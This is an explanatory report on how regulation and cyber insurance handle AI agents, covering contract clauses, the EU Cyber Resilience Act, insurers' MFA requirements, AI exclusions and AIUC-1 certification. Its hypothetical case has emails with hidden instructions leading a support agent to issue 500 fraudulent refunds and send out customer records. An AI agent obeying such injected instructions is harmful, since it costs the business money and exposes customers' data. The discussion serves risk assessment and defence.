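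The clause would go further than the EU's law in one way. It would cover contractors that *use* language models in government work as well as those that supply them, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That would include some deployers. But the revised version exempts trade secrets from the documentation requirement, so a vendor might withhold design details that a government buyer would need for its own threat model.

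The Pentagon has firmer instructions under the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, an annual defence policy law that took effect on 18 December 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and write it into its contract rules and its certification scheme for contractors. Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon would have to comply.

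A framework backed by certification could be much stronger than the withdrawn attestation form. But contractors have nothing to comply with under section 1513 until the Pentagon writes the framework into its rules. Whether they will then need threat models depends on those rules. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, the Pentagon must weigh the costs of its security requirements against their benefits. Threat modelling should do fairly well on that test, provided contractors don't have to wait weeks for an official to approve every small change.

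Two other sections deal with the Pentagon's own practices:

- Section 1512 gave it 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a security policy for its AI systems, and until 31 August to report on threats and security measures (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025)). The report also had to identify gaps in current practice, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape — and setting a legal minefield*.
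- Section 1533 requires a framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, with testing procedures and security requirements (WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025)). Testing a model is useful, but it cannot show what a particular department will connect the model to.

NIST's work on agents is voluntary for private companies, so it does not oblige them to assess an agent before using it. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. In January 2026 it asked the public for information on how to secure agents. The Five Eyes agencies refer developers to NIST's older Secure Software Development Framework, which includes risk modelling but is also voluntary.

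### The support agent, bought and built

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products sold in the EU, so this example assumes the retailer runs its support agent for shops in Ireland. The table shows who would have to do what once the Act applies in full.

| Rule | Agent bought from a vendor | Agent built in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Advice to the vendor and the retailer | Advice to the retailer |
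| Cyber Resilience Act, if the agent runs on the retailer's computers | The vendor must assess risk before sale; the retailer has no duty | No duty |
| Cyber Resilience Act, if the agent runs in the cloud | Usually no duty on either company | No duty, unless the agent supports an app that the retailer gives customers |
| GSA clause, if finalised | No duty outside US government contracts | No duty outside US government contracts |
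| Pentagon framework, once in its contract rules | No duty outside Pentagon contracts | No duty outside Pentagon contracts |

If the retailer builds its own agent to answer email, none of these rules requires anyone to assess it, because the company that supplies the language model sells a hosted service and the retailer sells no software. The same is usually true if the retailer buys a hosted agent.

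Data protection law still applies in every case. It requires the retailer to protect customers' personal data and to carry out an impact assessment if the processing is likely to put people at high risk. That assessment could well reveal the risk of the agent pasting one customer's details into a reply to another. It is less relevant to refund theft, because a thief may empty the refund budget without seeing anyone's personal data.

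Even in the best case, where a vendor supplies an installed agent, the assessment will have gaps. A vendor that advertises its agent for refunds has to consider forged emails, an obvious risk of that use. But it cannot know that a particular retailer's delivery-notes field accepts free text from customers, or that someone in the support team will give the agent a manager's login. The Act requires the vendor to warn users about known circumstances that could create significant risks, but does not require the retailer to act on the warning.

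There is a good argument for putting most of the duty on vendors. If 1,000 retailers bought the same agent and each spent sixteen hours threat modelling it from scratch, the work would take 16,000 hours. If the vendor spent sixteen hours and each retailer then spent three checking its own connections, it would take 3,016. The three hours are a guess, but most of the saving would remain even at six. Vendors also know their own software better, and a small shop may have nobody who could do the work well.

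The three hours still matter because the vendor cannot do that part, and the Drift breach showed how much depends on the access each customer grants. A legal duty on deployers could be limited to agents that can move money or open other people's records, which would exempt a business that only uses a chatbot to draft adverts. The duty would still be hard to enforce because no authority could inspect more than a tiny share of the companies involved.

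Without such a duty, the retailer's best option is still its contract. The Act lets buyers set stricter terms than the law does, but it does not entitle them to see the vendor's risk assessment, which goes into a file for the authorities. From December 2027, however, a vendor must write a risk assessment before releasing a new installed agent in the EU. The retailer would then be asking to read an existing document, so the vendor would find it much harder to refuse on grounds of cost.

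## How cyber insurers came to require multi-factor authentication

The EU's duty to assess risk will not apply to most companies that use agents, but insurers can set conditions for those companies without waiting for a law. In 2021, after heavy losses to ransomware, most cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second proof of identity at login. This is the main precedent for insurance changing how organisations handle security.

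### Underwriting, and why insurers once asked so little

Underwriting is the process by which an insurer assesses a risk and decides whether to cover it, at what price and on what conditions. A cyber underwriter usually starts with a form on which the applicant describes its business, the data it holds and its security. The underwriter can then refuse cover, charge more, cap the payout for some kinds of loss, or add an exclusion, which removes a kind of loss from cover.

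Insurance without conditions gives a company less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. In the earlier calculation, a firm that would bear £3m of a £6m loss expected a security review to save it £150,000. If an insurer agreed to pay £2m of that £3m, the firm's expected saving would fall to £50,000. The other £100,000 would go to the insurer, which would therefore have good reason to insist on the review.

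Some early insurers insisted on security. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) describes how AIG gave a 25% discount to customers whose security had passed an outside audit. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best insurers spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar helping clients avoid losses.

That approach faded as the market grew. Claims were rare and cyber policies very profitable, so more insurers started selling them. This created a soft market, in which insurance is plentiful and cheap. Companies bought from whichever insurer had the shortest form and required the fewest controls. An underwriter who demanded MFA would have lost the customer to one who didn't. Woods adds in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that this competition kept well-informed insurers from using what they knew.

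### The ransomware losses

Ransomware locks a company's files until the company pays, and from 2019 many gangs also stole data and threatened to publish it. Cyber claims had previously come mostly from lawsuits over stolen personal data, and these mainly affected large companies. Ransomware could stop a business of any size from operating, and many policies covered the lost income.

The broker Howden counted almost 9,000 claims in 2020 for policyholders' own losses under dedicated cyber policies, up from 1,000 in 2015, according to ITPro's *Cyber insurance premiums increased by a third in the last 12 months*. US insurers' loss ratio, the cost of claims as a share of premiums, rose from under 30% in 2018 to 70% in 2020. Some insurers had much higher ratios, including AIG at 130.6% in 2021, according to Woods and Wolff's figures.

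Insurers responded by raising prices and selling less cover, creating what the industry calls a hard market. Howden found that premiums rose 32% in the year to June 2021. The share of US brokers who reported a fall in the amount of cover insurers were willing to sell rose from 10% in early 2020 to over 70% a year later.

Underwriters could now turn customers away. RPS, a US insurance broker, reports that insurers had used easy underwriting to win business but abruptly stopped in 2020. In 2021, nearly all required MFA. Many refused to issue or renew a policy for a company without it, while others capped or excluded its cover for ransomware losses.

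### What 96 professionals described

*Between a rock and a hard(ening) place* (Mott, Turner and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed account of this period. It draws on interviews with 65 people, including underwriters, brokers, incident responders, police and insurance buyers, held between September 2021 and February 2022. The team then took the findings to an online workshop with 49 people, 31 of them new to the study, which brought the total to 96 participants.

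Everyone agreed that the market had hardened sharply, particularly from 2020. One interviewee's rule of thumb was "paying twice as much for half the cover". A buyer at a large organisation compared renewal to the television programme Dragons' Den. They presented slides on the organisation's security, and most of the insurers walked out or offered less money than before.

Mott and colleagues conclude that insurance can act as a form of governance, because insurers set security standards that companies had to meet to get cover. Underwriters recited from memory much the same list of controls, which they had drawn up from past claims. MFA was among the most common, along with offline backups, prompt software updates and tools that detect attacks on individual computers. Some also discussed enforcing standards during the policy, for example by withdrawing cover for attacks that used a newly discovered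 flaw if the customer had not fixed it by a set deadline.

The researchers interviewed 65 people, many of whom they found through their own contacts. Thirty worked in insurance and only seven bought it, so the study is good evidence of what insurers demanded but weaker evidence of what their customers did.

Some organisations could no longer get viable cover. Interviewees named local government, education, healthcare and manufacturing among the sectors that insurers avoided. A broker said insurers turned down new clients in such sectors "even when they're best in class". A council in that position could install MFA on every account and still be refused a policy, so the insurers' requirements gave it no reason to improve its security.

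By contrast, insurers still asked the smallest companies few questions before selling them standard policies, since a claim from a business with a few laptops would not cost much.

### Whether insurance spread MFA

Surveys suggest that companies buy security to get insurance. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for the insurance industry, cites a 2024 survey by Sophos in which 76% of companies had invested more in security to apply for cover. In another, by Delinea, about 96% had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Sophos and Delinea both sell such products, and neither figure is specific to MFA. Some of the companies would have bought the products anyway.

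Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen provides more careful evidence in the Geneva Association's report, where he summarises his research on US companies using records from one of the largest insurance brokers. In 2021 and 2022, a company's own answers about its security helped predict whether it got cover. Security scores from outside firms, which scan companies' systems from the internet, did not help predict this and had little effect on price. A company that wanted insurance therefore had a strong reason to be able to answer "yes" on the form, but much less reason to make improvements that were not on the form.

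Ning also found no evidence that companies became riskier after buying insurance. Moral hazard may be weak in practice, or insurers' conditions may have offset it.

The requirement probably sped up the spread of MFA, because nearly all insurers introduced it within about a year and many refused to cover companies without MFA. But none of this research compares MFA use among companies that sought cover with its use among similar companies that did not. Constant news about ransomware during this period would have persuaded some companies to adopt MFA without pressure from an insurer.

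### Whether MFA cut losses

MFA is very good at protecting individual accounts. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, 2023) studied business accounts on Microsoft's login service that had shown suspicious activity. MFA reduced the risk of account takeover by 99.22% overall, and by 98.56% when the password had already leaked. The researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells MFA, but the effect is too large for that to matter much.

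The reduction in insurance claims looks much smaller. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compares clients' security questionnaires with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divides the probability of a claim among companies without the control by the probability among companies with it. A ratio above 1 means companies with the control were less likely to have a claim. The last column assumes that 10 in every 100 companies without the control had a claim.

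| Control | Ratio | Claims per 100 companies with the control |
|---|---|---|
| MFA for all remote logins | 1.25 | 8.0 |
| MFA for all administrator accounts | 0.85 | 11.8 |
| MFA for the most sensitive data or systems | 0.84 | 11.9 |
| All three kinds of MFA | 1.44 | 6.9 |
| Tools that enforce secure settings on every system | 5.58 | 1.8 |

Companies with all three kinds of MFA had about 31% fewer claims, a much smaller reduction than 99%. Attackers who cannot steal a login may instead exploit a software flaw or find a server that MFA doesn't protect. Some companies probably also claimed to have MFA when they had only partly deployed it, which would make MFA look less effective than it is.

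These ratios are correlations, so the two below 1 don't show that those controls do harm. MFA on administrator accounts surely doesn't attract attackers, but the companies that had it may have been larger or more tempting targets, or the difference may be chance. The 5.58 is also doubtful as a measure of cause. Because 96% of companies had such tools, it depends on the few that didn't, and they may well have neglected other things too. Marsh McLennan looked at each control in isolation, so it could not separate these effects.

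The recovery in insurers' finances in 2022 is weak evidence that MFA reduced claims. In Woods and Wolff's figures, the typical loss ratio among the largest US cyber insurers fell from about three quarters in 2021 to about half in 2022. A 50% rise in premiums would produce that fall even if the total cost of claims stayed the same. Premiums had risen steeply, by roughly 100% in a year according to one participant in the Kent workshop. Woods and Wolff add that the war in Ukraine may have disrupted ransomware gangs.

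Woods and Wolff cite one case that suggests insurers can reduce claims directly. An insurer scanned its customers' networks and warned them about weaknesses that ransomware gangs were using. Its ransomware claims fell by 65% between April and September 2020, while ransomware claims were rising across the industry. The insurer had no comparison group, though, and its warnings were about exposed systems, not specifically MFA.

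Marsh's *MythBusters*, a joint study with the University of St. Gallen, found that buying insurance did not change a company's risk of a ransomware attack. But companies that added MFA to qualify for insurance would have done so before they bought the policy, so comparing their risk before and after the purchase could miss the benefit of MFA.

### The policy that Travelers cancelled

In April 2022 the insurer Travelers issued a cyber policy to International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer that had stated it used MFA. The law firm Reed Smith (2022) reports that the policy was worth $1 million and that ransomware hit ICS in May, apparently for the second time in two years. Travelers then discovered that MFA protected only the company's firewall, not its server or other systems, according to another law firm, Browne Jacobson.

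On 6 July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. Travelers argued that it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). On 26 August, the two companies jointly asked the court to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception". ICS would get nothing for this attack or any other claim (Insurance Journal, 2022).

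Because the two sides agreed, the court never had to decide whether ICS had lied or misunderstood the question. The case therefore did little to settle how much MFA a company needs before it can truthfully answer "yes".

The case shows why a false answer to an insurer can be riskier than a false statement on the US government's attestation form. After a ransomware claim, investigators look into how the attackers got in, and missing MFA is one of the first things they are likely to notice. Lawton (2022), in *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations*, thought the case could change how underwriters treat companies' statements about themselves.

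Insurers seldom go this far. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says insurers have not used the claims process to enforce the security measures that customers say they have, perhaps for fear of losing business or a court case. According to the Geneva Association, the broker Willis Towers Watson analysed 4,650 cyber claims and found that 92% of the losses customers reported were within their cover. An executive signing a form still can't be sure that the company's insurer will be lenient, and the company could lose its cover when it needs it.

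### Why the requirement took hold

MFA was familiar advice long before 2020, and insurers could have asked about it at any time. The requirement seems to have worked when it did because insurers had claims that pointed to a particular control, could check for that control with little effort, and had customers who could not easily find cover elsewhere.

In the soft market, some underwriters had almost no claims to learn from. One insurer quoted by Woods and Wolff had gone three years without one. Ransomware then brought thousands of claims, and investigations showed where the attackers had got in. Attackers still often get in through remote access. In 2024, 45% of the ransomware attacks in claims to the insurer Coalition began with a virtual private network, which staff use to connect from outside, and 18% with remote desktop software.

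Insurers acted on this experience before anyone had good statistics. One insurer told researchers that its new approach to ransomware came "from my understanding and not from real data". Marsh McLennan's comparison covered claims from the period when insurers were already introducing the requirement, so the comparison can't have been their original reason for it. A RAND researcher quoted in Insurance Times' *Combining application and claims data can help insurers* wants insurers to match application forms with claims more systematically, to learn which controls matter and by how much. Marsh McLennan tracks 12 controls, but threat modelling isn't one of them, so its data can't show whether threat modelling reduces claims.

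Small premiums limit what insurers can spend on checking a customer's security. An incident responder told Mott and colleagues that a reasonable security assessment costs at least £15,000, and that most organisations' policies don't cost much more. Asking about MFA costs almost nothing, and some insurers can now check the answer through partnerships with their customers' email providers.

Insurers could just as easily ask on a form whether a company has a threat model for its AI agent, but someone would have to read the document to judge its quality. If that took a specialist two hours at £150 an hour, the review would cost £300, which is a fifth of the premium on a £1,500 policy but less than 1% of the premium on a £50,000 policy. Insurers could therefore review large customers' threat models much more easily than a small retailer's.

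Insurers could enforce the MFA requirement because cover was scarce, and a customer who refused had few other insurers to try. A discount gives a company much less reason to act. The Geneva Association points out that saving $10,000 on a policy is unlikely to persuade a company to spend $100,000 on security. Being refused cover can cost the company far more, since some customers and suppliers require it to have insurance. The firm that skipped its review in the earlier example would have enough reason to do the review if it risked losing cover worth more than £80,000.

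One hard market is not enough to show that all three conditions are necessary. But the audits of around 2000 did not last once insurers had to compete for customers, which suggests that the scarcity of cover mattered a great deal.

### Uninsured companies, careless answers and falling prices

Many companies never apply for cyber insurance. Only about 10% of small and medium-sized firms worldwide have it, according to the Geneva Association. In the UK, the government's 2022 survey found that 43% of businesses had some form of it. Large companies are much more likely to be insured, so insurers have the least influence over small ones, which often lack security staff. Stricter requirements can reduce that influence if companies that would struggle to meet them give up on insurance.

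Companies that do fill in the form may answer it carelessly. A security consultant told Mott and colleagues about a client that had truthfully reported having attack-detection software on all its computers. Nobody had switched the software from learning mode to blocking mode, so the consultant could run a well-known password-stealing tool on one of the servers. Another company had a backup procedure but had not made a backup for 18 months. Insurers also worded their forms differently, and one broker had to deal with 15 versions before writing a single form to replace them. People who answer the same question over and over are unlikely to check the facts each time.

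The pressure also eases when insurance gets cheaper. According to NAIC (2025), the association of US state insurance regulators, US cyber insurance prices fell by an average of 5% in the last quarter of 2024. This was the first quarterly fall after seven years of increases, and it came even though the number of claims rose by almost 40% that year. *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* reports that the rating agency Fitch is worried about "naive capacity", meaning new insurers that expand aggressively without enough experience of claims. Such insurers could win customers by asking fewer questions, as others did before 2020.

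Insurers' standards will not necessarily fall back to their earlier level. A specialist quoted by Cybersecurity Dive says that companies with weak security may still face more scrutiny and restrictions on their cover. Insurers also have far more claims to learn from than they did ten years ago.

Companies will probably keep MFA after the hard market ends, because once they have bought the software and trained their staff, they have little reason to remove it. Threat modelling would be easier to drop, because every new or changed agent needs more of it, and a company could stop as soon as its insurer no longer asked for it.

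## How insurers treat AI agents in 2026

Many insurance policies sold in 2026 neither grant nor exclude cover for losses caused by AI. The industry calls this silent AI cover. In *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, the US law firm Fenwick gives the example of a cyber policy that could pay for a data breach involving an AI system because its wording didn't rule that out. The insurer may never have thought about the risk when it set the price.

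Insurers had the same problem with cyber attacks, which led to claims under property and liability policies not written with hacking in mind. In 2019, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, required insurers to make clear whether they covered such losses, and the change took several years to implement, according to Insurance Insider. There is no equivalent rule for AI. "We're relying on silent AI coverage in our cyber and technology policies," Jennifer Wilson of the broker WTW says in *The cyber market is still working out AI coverage*.

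*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and co-authors from insurers, universities and AI developers, argues that insurers have mostly not priced the risk from agents. Rosanes writes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to this risk may sit in conventional policies. AIUC sells insurance for agents and would gain if companies stopped relying on those policies. But Wilson's description of the market is consistent with this account, even if the exact share is uncertain.

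### The general liability exclusions

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which is part of the data company Verisk and writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Berkley, a US insurer, had already written a much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy.

| Exclusion | Policy it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI |
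| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only the personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability | Claims based on any use, deployment or development of AI |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as any machine-learning software that can produce material such as text, images or code. This definition clearly includes the language model inside an agent. PropertyCasualty360 (2025), which prints all three forms, notes that adding any of them will generally reduce a customer's cover.

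If a retailer's AI support agent wrongly tells a customer that a heater is safe to use in a bathroom and the customer is hurt, general liability insurance would normally cover the injury claim. With the CG 40 47 exclusion attached, the insurer could refuse. A stolen refund involves no injury or damaged property, so general liability insurance would probably not have covered it anyway. These exclusions therefore matter less than their publicity suggests for the security failures that threat modelling is best at finding.

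AI exclusions could still apply to many general liability claims. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, points out that a contractor might use AI for one estimate and do the rest of a job without it. If the estimate contributed to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. One question that Chubb, a large insurer, suggests for brokers is whether exclusions apply "even if AI is only part of the cause of loss".

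Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big “I”, a US association of insurance agents. Read literally, this could include a criminal who used AI to write a fraudulent email to a company that has no agents. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the exclusion also applies to a customer's AI policies and procedures. A company would therefore lose the same cover whether or not it had threat modelled its agents.

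### How many policies carry an exclusion

Most US insurers must file a new policy form with state regulators before using it, and the available counts of AI exclusions come from these filings. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. An insurer that files one form in 40 states can create 40 records, so there appear to be fewer insurers than records. The records in force average about 47 for each of the 50 jurisdictions covered.

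"In force" means only that an insurer may use the form. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters might add only to riskier customers' policies. Phillips (2026) reports in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* that more than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions, but some have not implemented them. Joe Lam, who helped write ISO's forms, told the trade publication Claims Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

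The filings show that many American insurers wanted the option, but not what share of policies has changed. One insurance start-up's founder predicted before the launch that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately. His company, Testudo, was about to sell replacement cover, and nothing in the filing data supports a figure that high. In Britain, Tom Hughes of the International Underwriting Association said in June 2026 that AI exclusions were "not appearing in any meaningful way" (Insurance Times, 2026).

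### Cyber policies and specialist cover

Cyber insurers are generally clarifying how existing policy wording applies to AI instead of excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), which is based on interviews with executives and analysts. QBE, for instance, will still pay for a conventional cyber incident if AI helped to cause it.

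Most cyber policies are written for security events, such as a break-in or an employee stealing data, but an agent can cause a loss while using access the company deliberately gave it. Some in the industry are discussing narrower exclusions, including one for an agent that works as designed and makes an expensive decision. Others worry that a single failed model could cause claims from thousands of customers at once.

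An insurer can reduce doubt by naming the AI losses it will cover, which the industry calls affirmative cover. However, a list of named risks can be read as excluding whatever it leaves out. *Your client’s staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*, in Insurance Business, reports that some insurers avoid specific wording for this reason.

Some insurers also sell separate AI policies. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured against models becoming less accurate over time, and Armilla sells cover for false outputs and wider AI liability. Testudo planned a policy that would cover accidental disclosure of protected data in an AI's output, which is close to one of the support agent's risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It counts a threat as covered if the seller's public material names it, and warns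 that substantially fewer would count under stricter evidence from actual contracts.

Erin Kenneally told Hinton (*AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026) that specialist policies are usually narrow and that their limits "can be rather low relative to the risk". Her company, DLTASKOP, sells evidence to underwriters.

### One attack and five policies

A hypothetical US retailer uses the same support agent as before, with a $200 limit on each refund and no daily limit. One night, emails with hidden instructions get the agent to pay criminals 500 refunds, totalling $100,000, and send them 2,000 customers' records. Investigators, lawyers and letters to customers cost another $60,000, and customers claim $40,000 in compensation.

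| Policy | What it might pay | Where the argument would arise |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | The $60,000 response and the $40,000 in claims | Whether hidden text in an email counts as unauthorised access |
| Crime | The $100,000 in refunds | Whether anyone stole the money, or the retailer paid it voluntarily |
| General liability | Perhaps some of the customers' privacy claims | Whether older data-breach exclusions, or CG 40 47 or CG 40 48, remove them |
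| The vendor's errors and omissions policy | Whatever the retailer can recover from the agent's maker | Whether the maker built it badly or the retailer gave it too much access |
| Directors' and officers' | Defence costs if investors sue over poor oversight | Whether an exclusion like Berkley's applies |

The cyber claim looks the most promising, but the criminals never logged in. They emailed a public address, and the agent opened the records with its own valid login. Leung and colleagues cite whether prompt injection is "unauthorized access to a Computer System" as an example of contested wording. Some cyber policies also cover accidental disclosure of personal data, and under such a policy the retailer might not need to prove unauthorized access.

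The refunds are harder to claim for. Crime policies often distinguish between a thief moving money through a computer and an employee being tricked into sending it, and may pay much less for the second. Here the agent had authority to issue refunds and no employee was deceived, so the crime insurer could argue that the loss fits neither description. If that argument succeeded and the cyber insurer paid in full, the retailer would still bear half of the $200,000, plus any deductible.

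Suing the vendor might recover some of that. In its report, AIUC expects such disputes to depend on whether the developer or the customer was at fault, and a retailer that had lent its agent a manager's login would have a weak case. Even if the retailer won, a small vendor whose own policy had an exclusion might be unable to pay.

An AI agent can also lose money without any crime. For example, an agent told to settle complaints quickly might refund $100,000 to customers who were owed nothing. That loss involves no intruder to trigger a cyber policy, no thief to trigger a crime policy and no injury to trigger general liability cover. Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, identified losses with "no conventional attacker" as the harder cases for cyber insurance. His company sells an alternative, but he seems to be right about the policy wording.

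Nobody can be sure how these arguments would end. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, told Claims Journal that no leading case yet shows how courts will interpret AI exclusions. A daily refund limit of $2,000 would have helped far more than better policy wording, because it would have cut the overnight theft from $100,000 to $2,000, which is probably less than the deductible.

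### What underwriters ask about agents

Underwriters have started to ask about AI agents. Snape's *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* cites CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, on what they look for. They want to know whether agents have only the access they need, whether something stops an agent before a high-impact action such as deleting data, and whether the company using them can see and respond to unusual behaviour.

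These are good questions to ask about the support agent. The company could answer one by checking the agent's separate login, another by checking the refund limit in the payment system, and a third by checking the log. But a company could easily answer without checking anything. Most respondents to the EMA survey were confident about their agents' access, although only about a third enforced least privilege. An applicant that confident would tick "yes" in good faith.

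Hughes told Insurance Times that insurers of directors and officers would see it as a red flag if a company's leaders could not tell a generative AI tool from an agent. Insurers can assess this general understanding in a meeting more easily than they can assess the permissions of 37 agents.

Specialists disagree about how much ordinary security questions still help. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and judged that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 329 (92%). MFA, for example, can confirm who logged in but not whether an agent's decision was right. William Altman of CyberCube says AI "amplifies existing" weaknesses, and recommends strong identity security and timely software updates.

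The disagreement is partly about which incidents to count. Kenneally included fabricated legal citations and other harmful outputs that involve no break-in. The thefts through Drift, by contrast, depended on stolen tokens, and conventional controls would have limited them. Her figure is a poor guide to agents as a group, but it suggests that an insurer could not reuse its 2021 form unchanged.

### AIUC-1 and the insurance sold with it

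AIUC has tried to give insurers a firmer basis for assessing agents than a form. Fortune (2025) reported that the company launched publicly in July 2025, with founders who had worked at Anthropic, in insurance and at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. An agent that meets them can qualify for AIUC's insurance.

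According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC first helps a company seeking certification fix gaps, then tests its agent for prompt injection, leaked data, unsafe tool calls, invented answers and harmful outputs. An audit of the evidence follows. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, uses an unauthorised refund as its example, which closely matches the case of the support agent. The evidence would include the settings that restrict the agent's tools, transaction limits and a record of every tool call. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. A retailer that passed such a test would have good reason to think its refund controls worked.

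Two of the controls come close to requiring a threat model. According to LatticeFlow AI, C001 calls for a list of risks specific to the application, including those from tool calls. C002 requires testing before deployment, and myctrl.tools' *Conduct pre-deployment testing* lists a risk assessment of any problems found as part of the expected evidence. Neither control, as described in these sources, calls for a diagram of data flows or trust boundaries. A team could satisfy both by starting from a standard catalogue of AI risks, without asking why the agent can read the delivery-notes field.

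C002 applies to changes that need "formal review or approval", so a company could decide that a new tool for editing contact details is too minor to count. AIUC's stricter advice to the Financial Stability Board is to reassess an agent whenever its tools, permissions or transaction limits change materially.

Few companies appear to have certified so far. *AIUC-1*, an unsigned wiki on ai-era.pages.dev, lists UiPath (business automation), Intercom (customer-service software) and ElevenLabs (voice agents). The wiki is weak evidence, and its list may be incomplete. Schellman was the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, and the British standards body BSI now offers certification too, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

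These companies are vendors, so a deployer may learn little about its own setup from their certificates. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser notes that the standard does not define "AI agent" and that the vendor chooses which agent, tools and data flows to include. He advises buyers to check that scope. If a retailer connected a certified agent to its refund system with a manager's login, the vendor's tests would not have covered that setup.

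Zeltser's larger concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this with credit rating agencies before 2008, which took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified unsafe agents. That gives AIUC a reason to be strict, but its strength depends on how much of each claim AIUC pays itself. AIUC also receives income from certification well before any large loss.

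### Whether the MFA precedent carries over

When insurers began requiring multi-factor authentication (MFA), a run of claims had pointed to the need for it, insurers could check for it cheaply, and customers had few alternatives. Insurers of AI agents do not yet have a comparable run of claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes the risk as one that can multiply quickly "with little loss history to model".

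Insurers can act without good statistics, as they did on ransomware, but by then they had seen the same kind of attack many times. The number of AI lawsuits has risen steeply, and many concern copyright, patents, privacy or discrimination. An insurer that learned from those cases would ask about training data and hiring tools, and might never ask about an agent's refund limit.

Checking an agent is also harder than checking a login. James Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, writes that the problem of pricing agents comes from their "thin" audit trail and "nondeterministic" behaviour. An underwriter who sees an agent refuse a forged request on Monday can't be sure it will refuse one on Tuesday. Some controls are easier to check. An insurer could use a screenshot to verify a spending limit set outside the model, and that limit holds whatever the model does. If insurers ever choose an equivalent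 of MFA for agents, a hard limit of this kind seems more likely than a threat model, because someone has to read a threat model.

The market is the biggest obstacle to insurers requiring threat models. US cyber insurance prices fell for the eighth consecutive quarter in early 2026, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best that Snape cites. The state regulators' association dates the first fall slightly later. While prices are falling, an underwriter that insists on a threat model could lose customers.

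Exclusions could make AI cover scarce even while cyber insurance stays cheap. Trades Coverage found no standard-market product that would replace what contractors lose under the new forms. If that became true for most businesses, the few specialist insurers could set conditions for cover. Yet Testudo promised before its launch that its policy would involve no "invasive, time-consuming audits". AIUC, by contrast, is relying on customers to accept a demanding test to get cover. The history of cyber insurance before 2020 suggests that they would rather avoid one, as Testudo expects.

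### Do exclusions make companies look?

Exclusions may still lead some companies to review their agents. The law firm Lathrop GPM advises businesses to bring their legal, risk, IT and compliance staff together to plan for AI risk. A company that does so will at least find out which agents it has.

An exclusion could also change the decision in the earlier calculation, where an insurer's promise to pay £2m of the loss reduced what a review was worth to the firm from £150,000 to £50,000. With an exclusion, the review would be worth £150,000 again. That would favour a review with a two-week delay, which costs £130,000, but would still not justify one with a four-week delay.

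This works only if the firm knows about the exclusion. Kenneally says most companies have lost protection "unbeknownst to them" and often without notice. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that most brokers' clients have not checked. A firm that wrongly believes it is insured will still value the review at £50,000. The exclusion then moves £2m of the loss from the insurer to the firm without changing how the firm deploys agents.

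Kenneally has a product to sell, and the filings are not enough to confirm her claim of "most". Still, her account is the more plausible for small companies. Fenwick warns that insurers can narrow cover through definitions and revised forms, without any clause headed "AI", so a customer may discover the gap only after making a claim. Large construction companies employ risk managers who watch for such changes, while smaller ones depend on their brokers. Wilson finds that brokers' expertise in AI varies widely.

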